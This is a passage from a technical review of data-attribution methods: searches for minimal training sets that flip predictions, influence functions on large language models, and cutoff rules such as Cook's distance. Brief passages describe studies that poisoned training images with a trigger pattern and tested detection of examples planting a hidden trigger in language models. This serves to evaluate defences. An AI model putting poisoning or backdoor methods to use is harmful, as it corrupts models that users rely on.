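Their simple algorithm sorts scores and adds them up, as Broderick and colleagues do, but the scores estimate changes in the query's predicted probability. If the estimated probability never crosses the decision threshold, the algorithm returns no set.

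The iterative algorithm tries to shrink that set:

1. Estimate the model's parameters after removing the current set.
2. At those parameters, recompute the gradients of the set's members and the Hessian of the remaining data.
3. Re-rank the members and keep only as many from the top as the new estimates require.
4. Repeat until the set stops shrinking.

This took 2.3 passes on average. The table gives each algorithm's average set size, the percentage of test texts for which the search found a set, and the percentage whose prediction flipped after retraining.

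| Dataset and features | Size, simple | Size, iterative | Found (%) | Flipped, simple (%) | Flipped, iterative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 247 | 151 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 484 | 303 | 79 | 76 | 72 |
| Essays, word counts | 352 | 134 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Essays, BERT | 484 | 135 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Emotions, word counts | 500 | 345 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Emotions, BERT | 524 | 327 | 83 | 78 | 71 |
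| Hate speech, word counts | 808 | 415 | 67 | 65 | 60 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 546 | 239 | 53 | 49 | 44 |
| Tweets, word counts | 345 | 177 | 99 | 98 | 91 |
| Tweets, BERT | 858 | 569 | 90 | 73 | 68 |

The percentages are of all test texts, so for movie reviews with word counts, nearly every set that the search found flipped the prediction. For tweets with BERT features, about a quarter of the iterative algorithm's sets failed to do so. The average sizes cover only the texts for which the search found a set. The average of 134 training essays, for example, is for the 12 per cent of predictions that were easiest to flip.

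The iterative algorithm's sets were much smaller, but they never flipped more predictions than the simple algorithm's sets and often flipped fewer. The nine identical rows from the mathematical analysis show how it can shrink a set too far. They give a weight of 0.9. Suppose the result changes if the weight drops below 0.815. The simple algorithm estimates that each removed row lowers the weight by 0.01, so it selects all nine, although removing five would lower the weight to 0.8. The iterative algorithm recomputes the effects using the curvature that remains without any of the nine rows. It estimates a drop of 0.19 per row, so it keeps only one row in the set to remove. Retraining without that row lowers the weight to just 0.889. The estimate is too large because the curvature left after removing the whole set is far too low for removing a small part of it.

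### Predictions for which the search finds nothing

Despite the low success rate on essays, a flipping set almost certainly exists for each of the other predictions. The task was to identify the top-scoring 10 per cent of essays, so removing every training essay with the predicted label would leave the model with only the other label to learn from.

Part of the difficulty may come from measuring influence on the probability itself. Suppose the model gives an essay a 0.01 probability of a top grade. Raising it to 0.50 requires increasing the log-odds, the model's score before conversion to a probability, by 4.6. But at 0.01 the probability rises by only 0.0099 per unit of log-odds, so a straight-line estimate puts the required increase at 49.5, almost eleven times the actual amount. When a prediction is confident, the search can then run out of examples even if a moderate change in the model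 would flip it. Computing influence on the log-odds would avoid this particular error.

Predictions closer to the threshold generally needed fewer removals, but Yang, Jain and Wallace also found small sets for some confident predictions.

### A review flipped by one example

In one case, the model wrongly classified a positive film review as negative. The review praised a film for turning a "sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer". Removing a single training example flipped the prediction. That example was a negative review that called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", and it had little in common with the first review beyond some vocabulary.

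Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions. A student whose essay received a low grade might argue that the decisive training essay was irrelevant. But the negative film review had a plausible label, so its influence on this query doesn't make it a bad training example. Someone still has to judge whether there is good reason to exclude it.

### Changing labels instead of removing examples

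A follow-up, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), looks for the fewest training labels to change in order to flip a prediction. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its inputs multiplied by the prediction error. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, removing the example takes away an error of size 0.1. Reversing the label changes the error by 1, from −0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.1 to −0.9, so the estimated effect is ten times as large.

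The sets were correspondingly smaller. For hate speech, the search selected an average of 49 labels to change, while the earlier iterative algorithm selected an average of 412 examples to remove. The averages were 139 and 637 for movie reviews, and 67 and 440 for loan applications.

These sets were less reliable, however. For movie reviews with word counts, the search found a set for every test text, but retraining flipped only 72 per cent of the predictions. For essays, it found sets for 77 per cent, and retraining flipped 40 per cent. The abstract's claim that changing fewer than 2 per cent of the labels can always flip a prediction is therefore too strong, and the paper's main text uses the word "usually" instead.

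The failures may occur because relabelling makes a confident model less certain, which increases the curvature of its loss. In the logistic version of the nine-row example, reversing four labels changes the weight by −1.41, but the estimated change is −1.75.

Yang, Xu and Yu also reversed 30 per cent of the training labels and searched for sets that would correct the resulting mistakes. In the hate speech data, 87 per cent of the examples selected for relabelling had wrong labels. In the loan data, only 34 per cent did, close to the 30 per cent expected by chance, while 63 per cent of the examples selected for removal had wrong labels. A smaller set of examples to relabel is therefore not necessarily better at locating errors in the data.

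### Why the top k may not be the most influential k

All these searches start by ranking examples by their individual influence. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the top k examples in such a ranking are not always the set of k with the largest combined effect, even in linear regression.

A search that ranks examples by influence score can miss the smallest set that changes a result. One reason is that the scores leave out Cook's correction for leverage, so removing an example with a low score and high leverage can change the result more than removing the example ranked first.

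Duplicates cause errors even when the leave-one-out effects are exact. If a dataset contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For the nine identical rows, with h = 0.1, this is 81. Statisticians call this masking, because each copy hides the effect of the others.

Suppose only four examples support a result, and the result changes if removing some of them has a total effect of 4.5 or more. Examples A and B each have an effect of 1.5, negligible leverage and no interaction with the others. C and D are identical, each with a leverage of 0.4. Removing either one alone has an effect of 1.0, but removing both has an effect of 6.0.

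| Search | Estimated or actual total | Set found |
|---|---|---|
| Add influence scores | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.2 | None |
| Add exact leave-one-out effects | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 | A, B, C, D |
| Remove the top example, retrain and repeat | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 5.0 = 9.0 | A, B, C, D |
| Check every pair | 6.0 | C, D |

Removing only the last two examples is enough to change the result, but no search based on single removals starts with them. A search that retrains after each removal finds D's large effect only after it has removed C.

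Examples can also cancel each other's effects. Suppose the model's prediction for training example A is 0.1 too high, and removing example B lowers that prediction by 0.5, leaving it 0.4 too low. Removing A may now push the model's output on the query in the opposite direction from before, so removing both examples can have less effect than removing only one.

Recomputing the scores after every removal helps with cancellation. Hu and colleagues proved that this method finds the best pair in their cancellation setting, provided the pair includes the most influential single example. In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, the method also had a larger average effect than a fixed ranking at every set size they tested. For the network, they averaged over five models, so removing k examples this way would normally require 5k training runs, and they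 used approximations to reduce the work.

### Hidden outliers in linear regression

In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested how often such problems matter in realistic regressions. They counted a method as failing if removing less than 1 per cent of the data could change a coefficient's sign but the method found no set that did so.

Influence scores can miss even a single extreme outlier. In one simulation, 1,000 points lay along a falling line and one more was added at x = y = 1,000,000. The added point pulled the slope from about −1 to nearly +1. Because the fitted line then passed almost exactly through that point, its residual was close to zero, and so was its influence score. Exact leave-one-out effects did identify the point.

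Exact leave-one-out effects also failed in an example with ten outliers. The slope was −0.99 for the other 1,000 points, and adding the distant cluster of ten outliers changed it to 0.52. Influence scores and leave-one-out effects both selected a mix of outliers and ordinary points, and removing the ten points that either method selected left the slope positive. Removing one point at a time and recomputing the effects after each removal identified exactly the ten outliers.

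The two additive methods also failed on real data. In a regression relating the activity of two genes across 65,539 mouse cells, removing 172 cells changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003, but the additive methods didn't change the sign even when allowed to remove up to 656. In a sample of 340 houses, they missed three houses with swimming pools whose removal changed the estimated effect of pool size on price from positive to negative. The researchers had thinned the housing data so that three houses made up about 1 per cent of it.

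The method that recomputed exact effects after each removal passed every test. With 75,000 observations and 50 variables, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores. Huang and colleagues recommend the exact method for linear regression. They also recommend plotting the data, since a plot would have revealed many of the missed outliers.

Their assessment is compatible with the proof that this method can fail, because Hu and colleagues look for the single most influential set of a given size, while Huang and colleagues ask whether any sufficiently small set changes the conclusion. If two of 10,000 observations could overturn a study, finding three that do so is nearly as informative as finding the two. Showing that no small set changes the conclusion requires a different kind of algorithm that gives a lower bound on the size of such a set. Huang and colleagues cite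 several for linear regression.

### Choosing sets by information

Tailor and colleagues choose whole sets by their information gain or information loss about the query, instead of adding up separate scores. They approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, and build the set one example at a time. For information gain, the next example is the one with the largest value of

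(covariance with the query)² / (noise + variance of the candidate).

Both the covariance and the variance are conditional on the examples already chosen, so a near-duplicate of a chosen example scores lower. With noise and prior variance both equal to 1, the first of two identical measurements provides 0.35 nats of information and the second provides 0.20.

This preference is useful for building a small training set, but it can be wrong for removal, because removing only one of two duplicates leaves the other to support the prediction. Information loss suits removal better because it starts from the full dataset. But a search that picks one example at a time can still miss two examples that matter only together.

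The assumed noise also determines how much the method differs from an ordinary ranking. If the noise in the example rises from 1 to 100, the second measurement provides 99 per cent as much information as the first. Tailor and colleagues proved that, as the noise grows, information gain and loss for sets of a fixed size both approach a simple sum over the members. They tuned the noise separately for their experiments.

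They tested removal by taking correctly classified queries, removing the training examples each method selected, and retraining from scratch. On Fashion-MNIST, their new methods caused more misclassifications than any alternative at every set size. The new methods also led on CIFAR-10, but TRAK was very close. For a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, influence functions with EK-FAC did best for small sets. All methods could select only examples with the query's label, which may have favoured the new methods because their scores ignore labels.

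Retraining noise makes these counts less reliable. The researchers tried progressively larger sets and stopped as soon as the retrained network misclassified the query. Suppose networks trained on the full data misclassify a query in 10 per cent of runs. Five attempts would then produce at least one misclassification 41 per cent of the time, even if the removed examples had no effect. Removing a set convincingly flips a neural network's prediction only if the misclassification recurs over several runs, and more often than it does without the removal. A logistic regression with a unique minimum doesn't have this problem.

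Another test used examples known to cause the prediction. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images and changed their labels, so that the network misclassified test images with the same pattern. For each query, 50 training images were responsible. Information loss ranked all of them in its top 50, while EK-FAC influence found about 6 per cent of them. But comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5 per cent, so the task didn't require a method that accounts for interactions.

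Information gain did much better than information loss at selecting training data, a reversal of their earlier ranking. Networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 35.3 per cent accuracy when the images were selected by information gain, compared with 30.8 per cent for random images and 23.2 per cent for images selected by EK-FAC influence. Unbalanced classes explained much of the additive methods' poor performance, as in the selection experiments of *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*.

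### More than one flipping set

Even a search that finds the smallest possible set may not identify a unique group of responsible examples. For the earlier probability of 0.56, suppose ten training examples each have an actual effect of 0.021 and their effects add up. Removing any two lowers the probability to 0.518, and removing any three lowers it to 0.497, which flips the prediction. There are 120 such sets of three, and each example belongs to 36 of them.

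A search returns only one of these sets, and tiny errors in the scores may determine which one. Yang, Jain and Wallace note that this complicates their proposal for contesting decisions, since different sets could support different objections. If the training procedure is random, the set may also change with the random seed. Showing that removing examples 1, 2 and 3 flips the decision does not show that they mattered more than examples 4 to 10.

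## Tests on large language models

Every search for a flipping set ends with retraining the model, which nobody can do routinely for a language model whose pretraining takes months. Researchers rely on smaller experiments instead, and these test different claims:

| Experiment | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune again without the selected examples | The effect of removal, for fine-tuning data only |
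| Pretrain a small model on many subsets | The effect of keeping or removing groups, at a small scale |
| Search for documents known to state a fact | Whether high-scoring documents are relevant |
| Give the selected examples more weight | Whether reweighting has the predicted effect |
| Rewrite the selected examples | Whether they are a good place to change the data |

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, stress that removing, reweighting and replacing data raise separate questions, so an estimate for one of these actions doesn't justify taking another.

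A relevant training example can get a low leave-one-out score even when the score is exact. If the nine-row example from the mathematical analysis has N identical rows instead, the feature's weight is N/(N + 1), and removing one row lowers it by 1/(N(N + 1)). The drop is 0.5 when N is 1, 0.011 when N is 9 and 0.0004 when N is 50. All fifty rows are relevant, and removing them together would lower the weight from 0.98 to 0. But a perfect leave-one-out score would rank each of them below any other row with an effect of 0.001, and a retrieval test would count that ranking as a failure.

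### Influence scores for a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They checked the approximation on much smaller networks, including image classifiers and a small transformer, but not on the large models. They compared it with the PBRF, which stays close to the trained parameters, rather than with retraining. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the iterative solver LiSSA did, with far less computation, and both agreed with it better than dot products of gradients did.

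Grosse and colleagues also computed the scores using the weights of the feed-forward layers but not those of the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. An example that mainly changes the attention weights could therefore get a low score.

Grosse and colleagues also left most of the pretraining data out of their searches, because computing a gradient for every document would have taken about as much computation as pretraining. For some searches, they considered only documents that shared distinctive words with the query. This filter excludes influential text that makes the same point in different words. For other searches, they processed many queries together and scanned a sample of the data, which can miss rare documents.

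The scores had a heavy tail that roughly followed a power law. For the queries tested, the top 1 per cent of scanned sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence. Influence was therefore concentrated, but still spread over many sequences, since the top 1 per cent of a scan of ten million would contain 100,000. These percentages are shares of estimated scores, so removing the top 1 per cent would not necessarily remove the same share of the behaviour.

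The most influential training sequences tended to share a theme with the query in the larger models, but more often shared only words with it in the smaller ones. Influence fell to nearly zero when a sequence contained the query's key phrases in reverse order. These patterns suggested how the models generalise, but Grosse and colleagues could not check them by removing the sequences and pretraining again.

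### Negative results after fine-tuning

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters on data in which they already knew which examples mattered. They then tested whether influence functions could find harmful examples in a mixed dataset, match a query with training examples of the same class, and find examples that had planted a hidden trigger. Comparing the model's internal representations of the query and the training examples worked much better than influence functions.

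They proposed three causes: the inverse Hessian is inaccurate at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. All three are plausible, but without an exact inverse for comparison, the tasks can't show how much each contributed. The tasks also measure relevance, but a harmful example among many similar ones may have little effect on its own, like one of the fifty identical rows.

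Two papers from late 2026 are relevant to this result. One found that the choice of loss and the method of combining token scores can cause most of a retrieval failure. The other argued that researchers had confused the question of whether influence functions select the right examples with the question of whether deleting or upweighting those examples is an effective way to change a model.

### Why retrieval benchmarks disagree

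Benchmarks disagree on whether gradient methods outperform BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that these benchmarks differ in their training text, queries and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflicting rankings. They built a benchmark that let them change one property at a time.

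They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on invented facts. In the first task, each of 50 made-up functions always returns the same made-up symbol, and 1 to 50 documents of about 140 words describe each function. The second task repeats the first but adds an equal number of distractors, which are single lines that copy the wording of the query and end in the right symbol but concern a different function. The third task teaches arbitrary rules for sorting objects into two queues.

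If N documents support a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. On the first task, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per function to 0.45 with fifty, and TRAK's fell from 0.88 to 0.07. BM25 found every document, because each function has a unique name. Representation similarity, which had done well for Li and colleagues, averaged only 0.10, and 0.00 with distractors. It may be better at identifying broad categories, such as harmful text, than at telling one function from 49 others.

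Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the training loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

The gradient on the right belongs to the negative log-odds, which lack the factor 1 − p. If the model has memorised a document and predicts its key token with a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy multiplies that token's contribution by 0.01. The average over the whole document then dilutes it further. Yu and colleagues tried replacing cross-entropy with log-odds for the training documents, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table gives the average recall over different numbers of documents per fact:

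| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | Dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
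| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The two methods use the same gradients, so the difference between their results shows how much the approximate inverse Hessian helps. The difference is large under cross-entropy but almost disappears on the function tasks once both changes are made. With those changes, a dot product without a Hessian finds nearly every document on these tasks, so a bad Hessian can't be the main reason for the earlier failure. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC still has a clear advantage.

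The low scores with distractors have a simpler cause, the difference in length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractor. Summing the log-odds scores instead raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC.

Two features of the experiment limit these conclusions. First, the fine-tuning was severe enough to lower accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5 per cent to between 19.7 and 33.9 per cent in the three models checked. The models had memorised many documents, and the factor 1 − p is most harmful for memorised documents. Second, Yu and colleagues used almost no damping and built EK-FAC from the real labels, which gives the empirical Fisher, a matrix that nearly vanishes on memorised data. EK-FAC may therefore perform better than these results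 suggest when the labels are drawn from the model's predictions, as Grosse and colleagues did.

### Finding documents and removing them

Yu and colleagues then ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark with 1.56 million training examples from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated to show which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it had learned in the process. These facts had 11,522 annotated examples. They used each method to select the same number of examples to remove, then fine-tuned the original model again without them. They used eight random seeds for the gradient methods and three for the first two rows of the table. Models trained on all the data got 86 per cent of the 50 facts right. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

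| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Dot product, cross-entropy | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

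Removing every example known to state the facts did less damage than removing EK-FAC's selection, which contained only 17 per cent of them. BM25 is far better than EK-FAC at retrieving examples that state a fact, so a researcher who wants to show where a fact appears in the data should prefer it. But it is far worse at finding the examples whose removal does damage, which makes its ranking a poor guide to which examples the model's answers depend on.

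The last column, which shows the drop on other facts that involve the same kind of relation, such as a person's place of birth, suggests why. EK-FAC's selections apparently include examples that teach the model to answer that kind of question. Without them, the model does worse on all such facts, though the drop is about three times as large on the 50 targets.

With the same loss, EK-FAC's selection lowered accuracy by 22 or 23 points more than the dot product's did, so an approximate inverse Hessian was clearly better than none. The test can't show how much an exact inverse would add. It also can't isolate interactions between examples, because each method removed a different set and Yu and colleagues did not compare predicted changes with actual ones.

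The improvement from log-odds is surprising because the model was trained on cross-entropy, so the influence formula calls for cross-entropy gradients. Redundancy may explain it, though the experiment doesn't test this. When many examples support a fact, the model predicts it confidently, so each example has a small gradient. Once most of them are removed, the model is less confident and each remaining example matters more. Using log-odds drops the factor 1 − p from the gradient, which may partly correct for this interaction that the additive estimate misses.

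### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the selected examples fixed and varied what they did with them. They fine-tuned four models with between one and seven billion parameters on 64,000 instructions and responses. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they scored each training example by its effect on the probability of abstaining answers to 300 such questions. They selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it (2.5 per cent of the data each).

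One high-scoring example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its response declined. For each set, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the original model again after one of these changes:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- replacing their responses with a refusal to answer
- replacing their responses with a statement of willingness to comply

They used the same data order in every run and repeated the changes on random sets for comparison.

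Deleting and upweighting had weak, inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did better than the same change to random examples, and some results went in the wrong direction. Using 800 or 3,200 examples, or other weights, didn't produce a consistent pattern. A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, used the benchmark HarmBench to measure safety. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 with all its data, 0.825 without the examples that should encourage refusal, and also 0.825 without those that should discourage it.

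Rewriting had much larger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after some of its training responses became refusals:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
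| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. In Qwen3.5-2B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 0.75 to 0.64 when Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples. This side effect was worse in the safety test. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252 after they rewrote the highest-scoring examples as refusals.

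These results support the claim that influence scores find examples related to a behaviour, but not that they predict the effect of removing those examples, because rewriting a response gives the example a new gradient that the original score doesn't account for. Both ends of the ranking contained many unanswerable questions, and rewriting the responses at either end increased abstention. A large score of either sign was therefore informative about an example's topic, though the sign was a poor guide to the effect of deletion. Rewriting is also a stronger change than deletion, just as relabelling an example in logistic regression usually has a larger effect than removing it.

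Deletion may have failed for several reasons, which this design can't separate. Luo and colleagues computed EK-FAC only for the feed-forward layers. They removed 1,600 examples at once, but similar ones may have remained among the other 62,400. Training lasted one epoch, so the models may have been far from a minimum. The scores estimate changes in the probability of particular answers, whereas another language model judged whether the responses counted as abstaining, and a small rise in probability may not change any response.

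In a comparison with TRAK, dot products and other ways of selecting examples, EK-FAC's selections had the largest lasting effects. But that comparison used only rewriting, on the smallest model. Repeating it with deletion would show whether a better Hessian approximation helps. Measuring the answers' probabilities after deletion would show whether the scores failed or the outcome measure was too coarse.

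### Redundancy in pretraining data

Testing group interactions requires many retrained models, so Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, worked with a language model of only 50 million parameters. They pretrained it on subsets of a pool of ten billion tokens of web text and measured its loss on five sets of test questions. Their method, also called GRASP, predicts the benefit of training on a subset T as

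Σ aᵢ − λ‖Σ φᵢ‖², with both sums over the members of T.

The score aᵢ measures how relevant document i is to the test questions. The vector φᵢ is a short summary of the document, made from the model's last hidden layer and its prediction errors. The second term penalises redundancy. For two documents whose vectors have length 1, the penalty is 4λ if the vectors are identical, 2λ if perpendicular and 0 if opposite.

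This penalty has the same form as the pairwise term in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* if the target's curvature is assumed to be equal in all directions. Both ignore the training curvature lost when documents are removed. In practice, Min and colleagues split the penalty into several parts and used retraining results from development tasks to choose a weight for each.

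The average rank correlation between GRASP's predictions and the actual results was 0.361. It was 0.174 for TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients from several points in training, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. Retraining noise doesn't explain GRASP's lead. When Min and colleagues retrained on each of 30 subsets with three random seeds for SciQ, a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.414 for GRASP and 0.235 for TRAK.

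They also tested parts of the formula separately:

| Version | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.086 |
| Relevance and each document's own penalty | 0.187 |
| Penalties for pairs only | 0.246 |
| Pair penalties randomly reassigned to other pairs | 0.237 |
| Full method | 0.360 |

The score in the second row is still additive because a document's own penalty doesn't depend on the rest of the subset. That score provides more than a third of the gain over relevance alone. Reassigning the pair penalties lowers the full method's correlation by 0.123, which is the clearest evidence that it matters which documents overlap.

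Subset size affects the results as the mathematics would suggest. For SciQ, when the subsets kept half the data, the correlation was 0.285 with relevance only and 0.503 with the full method. When they kept 99 per cent, the correlation was 0.210 with both.

Min and colleagues thus isolated interactions better than the other language-model studies here, but their results provide little evidence about the Hessian, because they did not test EK-FAC and their own score uses only quantities from the last layer. The relevance score alone did worse than TracIn, so it would be useful to know how much the same penalty would improve TracIn on these subsets. GRASP may also have an advantage because its weights are fitted. Its correlation on a set of logic questions was 0.470 with weights chosen on those questions, but 0.298 with weights chosen on SciQ.

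In a practical test, GRASP selected training text for a model with one billion parameters. The model's loss on other web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 for a model trained on randomly selected text, and its accuracy on SciQ was 34.0 per cent, compared with 32.0. As with Heo and colleagues' selection of fine-tuning data for Llama, these results show that the chosen data are useful, but not that the predicted effects are accurate.

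### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin and colleagues argue that usefulness is the right standard for pretraining. A ranking of documents applies to one training run, and the documents that helped a model most may add little once it has learned from them. They would use attribution to discover a property that valuable documents share, turn it into a simple filter, and test the filter on new text. The filter should outperform methods that need less computation, such as quality classifiers, when every method gets the same total computation, including that used to compute influence scores. If such filters don't outperform those methods, Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails.

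The paper by Matlin and colleagues reports no new experiments, but its main example shows why the unit of removal matters. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens and used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic output. According to Matlin and colleagues, dropping the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21 per cent.

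Coalson and colleagues then scored single tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and penalised the worst clusters of tokens during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, in models with up to a billion parameters. Document scores had mixed a few important tokens with many irrelevant ones, as in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues. But this method changed the scores, the unit being scored and the intervention together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. We also can't tell whether a simple classifier for toxic words would have worked as well with less computation.

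Researchers can test whether influence scores are useful by building a filter based on what the top documents have in common, but the result doesn't show whether the scores were accurate. If the filter fails on new text, the scores may have been wrong, or the researchers may have misread what the documents shared. Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models to distinguish these two explanations. A filter can also select good text even if the scores it was based on were poor estimates of the effect of removing any document.

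## How many top-ranked examples to call influential

Researchers who remove or rewrite training data usually decide in advance how many examples to select, such as 1,600 in the experiments on abstention. *Influential Instances* describes the general problem that a list of the ten most influential examples may contain only three that matter, and no value of the score marks the boundary.

### Why there is no universal cutoff

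Whether a change is large enough to matter depends on the question. Suppose removing one training example lowers the probability of one prediction from 0.51 to 0.49 and of another from 0.90 to 0.88. Both changes are 0.02, but with a decision threshold of 0.50, only the first changes the decision. Removing the same example may have no noticeable effect on the average loss over a large test set.

The number of examples to call influential also depends on whether they are removed one at a time or together. The previous section's fifty identical rows can all fall below a cutoff set for single removals, even though removing all fifty reduces the weight they support to zero. The cutoff also has to change with the damping, because damping rescales the scores.

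### A fixed inspection budget

The simplest rule divides the available time by the time needed per example:

k = total time / time per example.

*Influential Instances* describes a hospital where checking one patient's records could take an hour or more. With 40 hours available, staff could check about 40 patients, and the chapter recommends starting with the most influential ones. This assumes only that errors near the top of the ranking do more harm than errors further down. But the cutoff of 40 depends on how many patients staff have time to check, so it doesn't show how many are influential.

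Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *Influence Sketching*, used a ranking this way to look for undetected malware. They trained a logistic regression on 2.3 million program files that an automatic system had labelled clean or malicious. The model classified 1,780 of the files labelled clean as malicious. That was too many to check by hand, but only 133 were among the most influential 1 per cent. The researchers inspected the ten most influential of these, and eight were malicious or suspicious.

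That is a good result for ten inspections. But they didn't inspect any of the less influential disagreements, so nobody knows how many mislabelled files a cutoff at 133 would miss.

### Cutoffs from regression

Statisticians have proposed numerical cutoffs for linear regression. Cook measured the effect on all the coefficients together:

D = (b − b₋ᵢ)ᵀ XᵀX (b − b₋ᵢ) / (p s²) = (tᵢ² / p) · vᵢ / (1 − vᵢ).

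Here b and b₋ᵢ are the coefficients with and without observation i, X contains the inputs, p is the number of coefficients and s² is the estimated error variance. On the right, tᵢ is the studentised residual and vᵢ is the leverage. The first expression also defines a confidence region for the coefficients, so Cook could express D as a confidence level by comparing it with the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. If D equals the median of that distribution, deleting the observation moves the coefficients to the edge of their 50 per cent confidence region.

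Cook wrote that this "may be cause for concern", and that in an uncomplicated analysis every observation would stay well within a 10 per cent region. Later analysts turned the remark into a rule and flagged observations with D above the 50 per cent point or above 1. The two cutoffs are close for models with more than a few coefficients. Wojnowicz and colleagues point out that Cook intended D as a measure of distance, not a significance test.

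The rule flags very little in large datasets. The average leverage is p/n and a typical tᵢ² is about 1, so a typical D is about 1/n, or 0.000001 for a million observations. D also combines all the coefficients, whereas influence scores usually concern one query. Cook's paper gives a separate measure for a single prediction, which ranges from 0 to p times D.

DFBETAS measures the effect on one coefficient, in units of its standard error:

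DFBETAS = (bₖ − bₖ₍₋ᵢ₎) / (s₍₋ᵢ₎ √Cₖₖ),

where s₍₋ᵢ₎ is the error's estimated standard deviation without observation i and Cₖₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Lecture notes from Utah State University give a cutoff of 1 for up to 30 observations and 2/√n for more. The notes call this a "rough rule of thumb" and suggest that plots are probably better. The cutoff 2/√n comes from *Regression Diagnostics*, a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. As the University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* explains, they chose it so that it would flag about the same proportion of observations at any sample size.

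That property is a weakness in large datasets, because the rule flags the tails of the distribution even if no observation in them has much effect on the coefficient. If the coefficient is a mean, DFBETAS is roughly the observation's distance from the mean in standard deviations, divided by √n. The rule therefore flags every observation more than two standard deviations from the mean. In normally distributed data that is 4.6 per cent of the observations, or about 45,500 out of a million. Even the most extreme of the million is only about five standard deviations out, so deleting it would move the mean by 0.005 standard errors.

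### A share of the total influence

Another rule adds up the scores from the top and stops at a chosen share q of the total. The count is the smallest k for which

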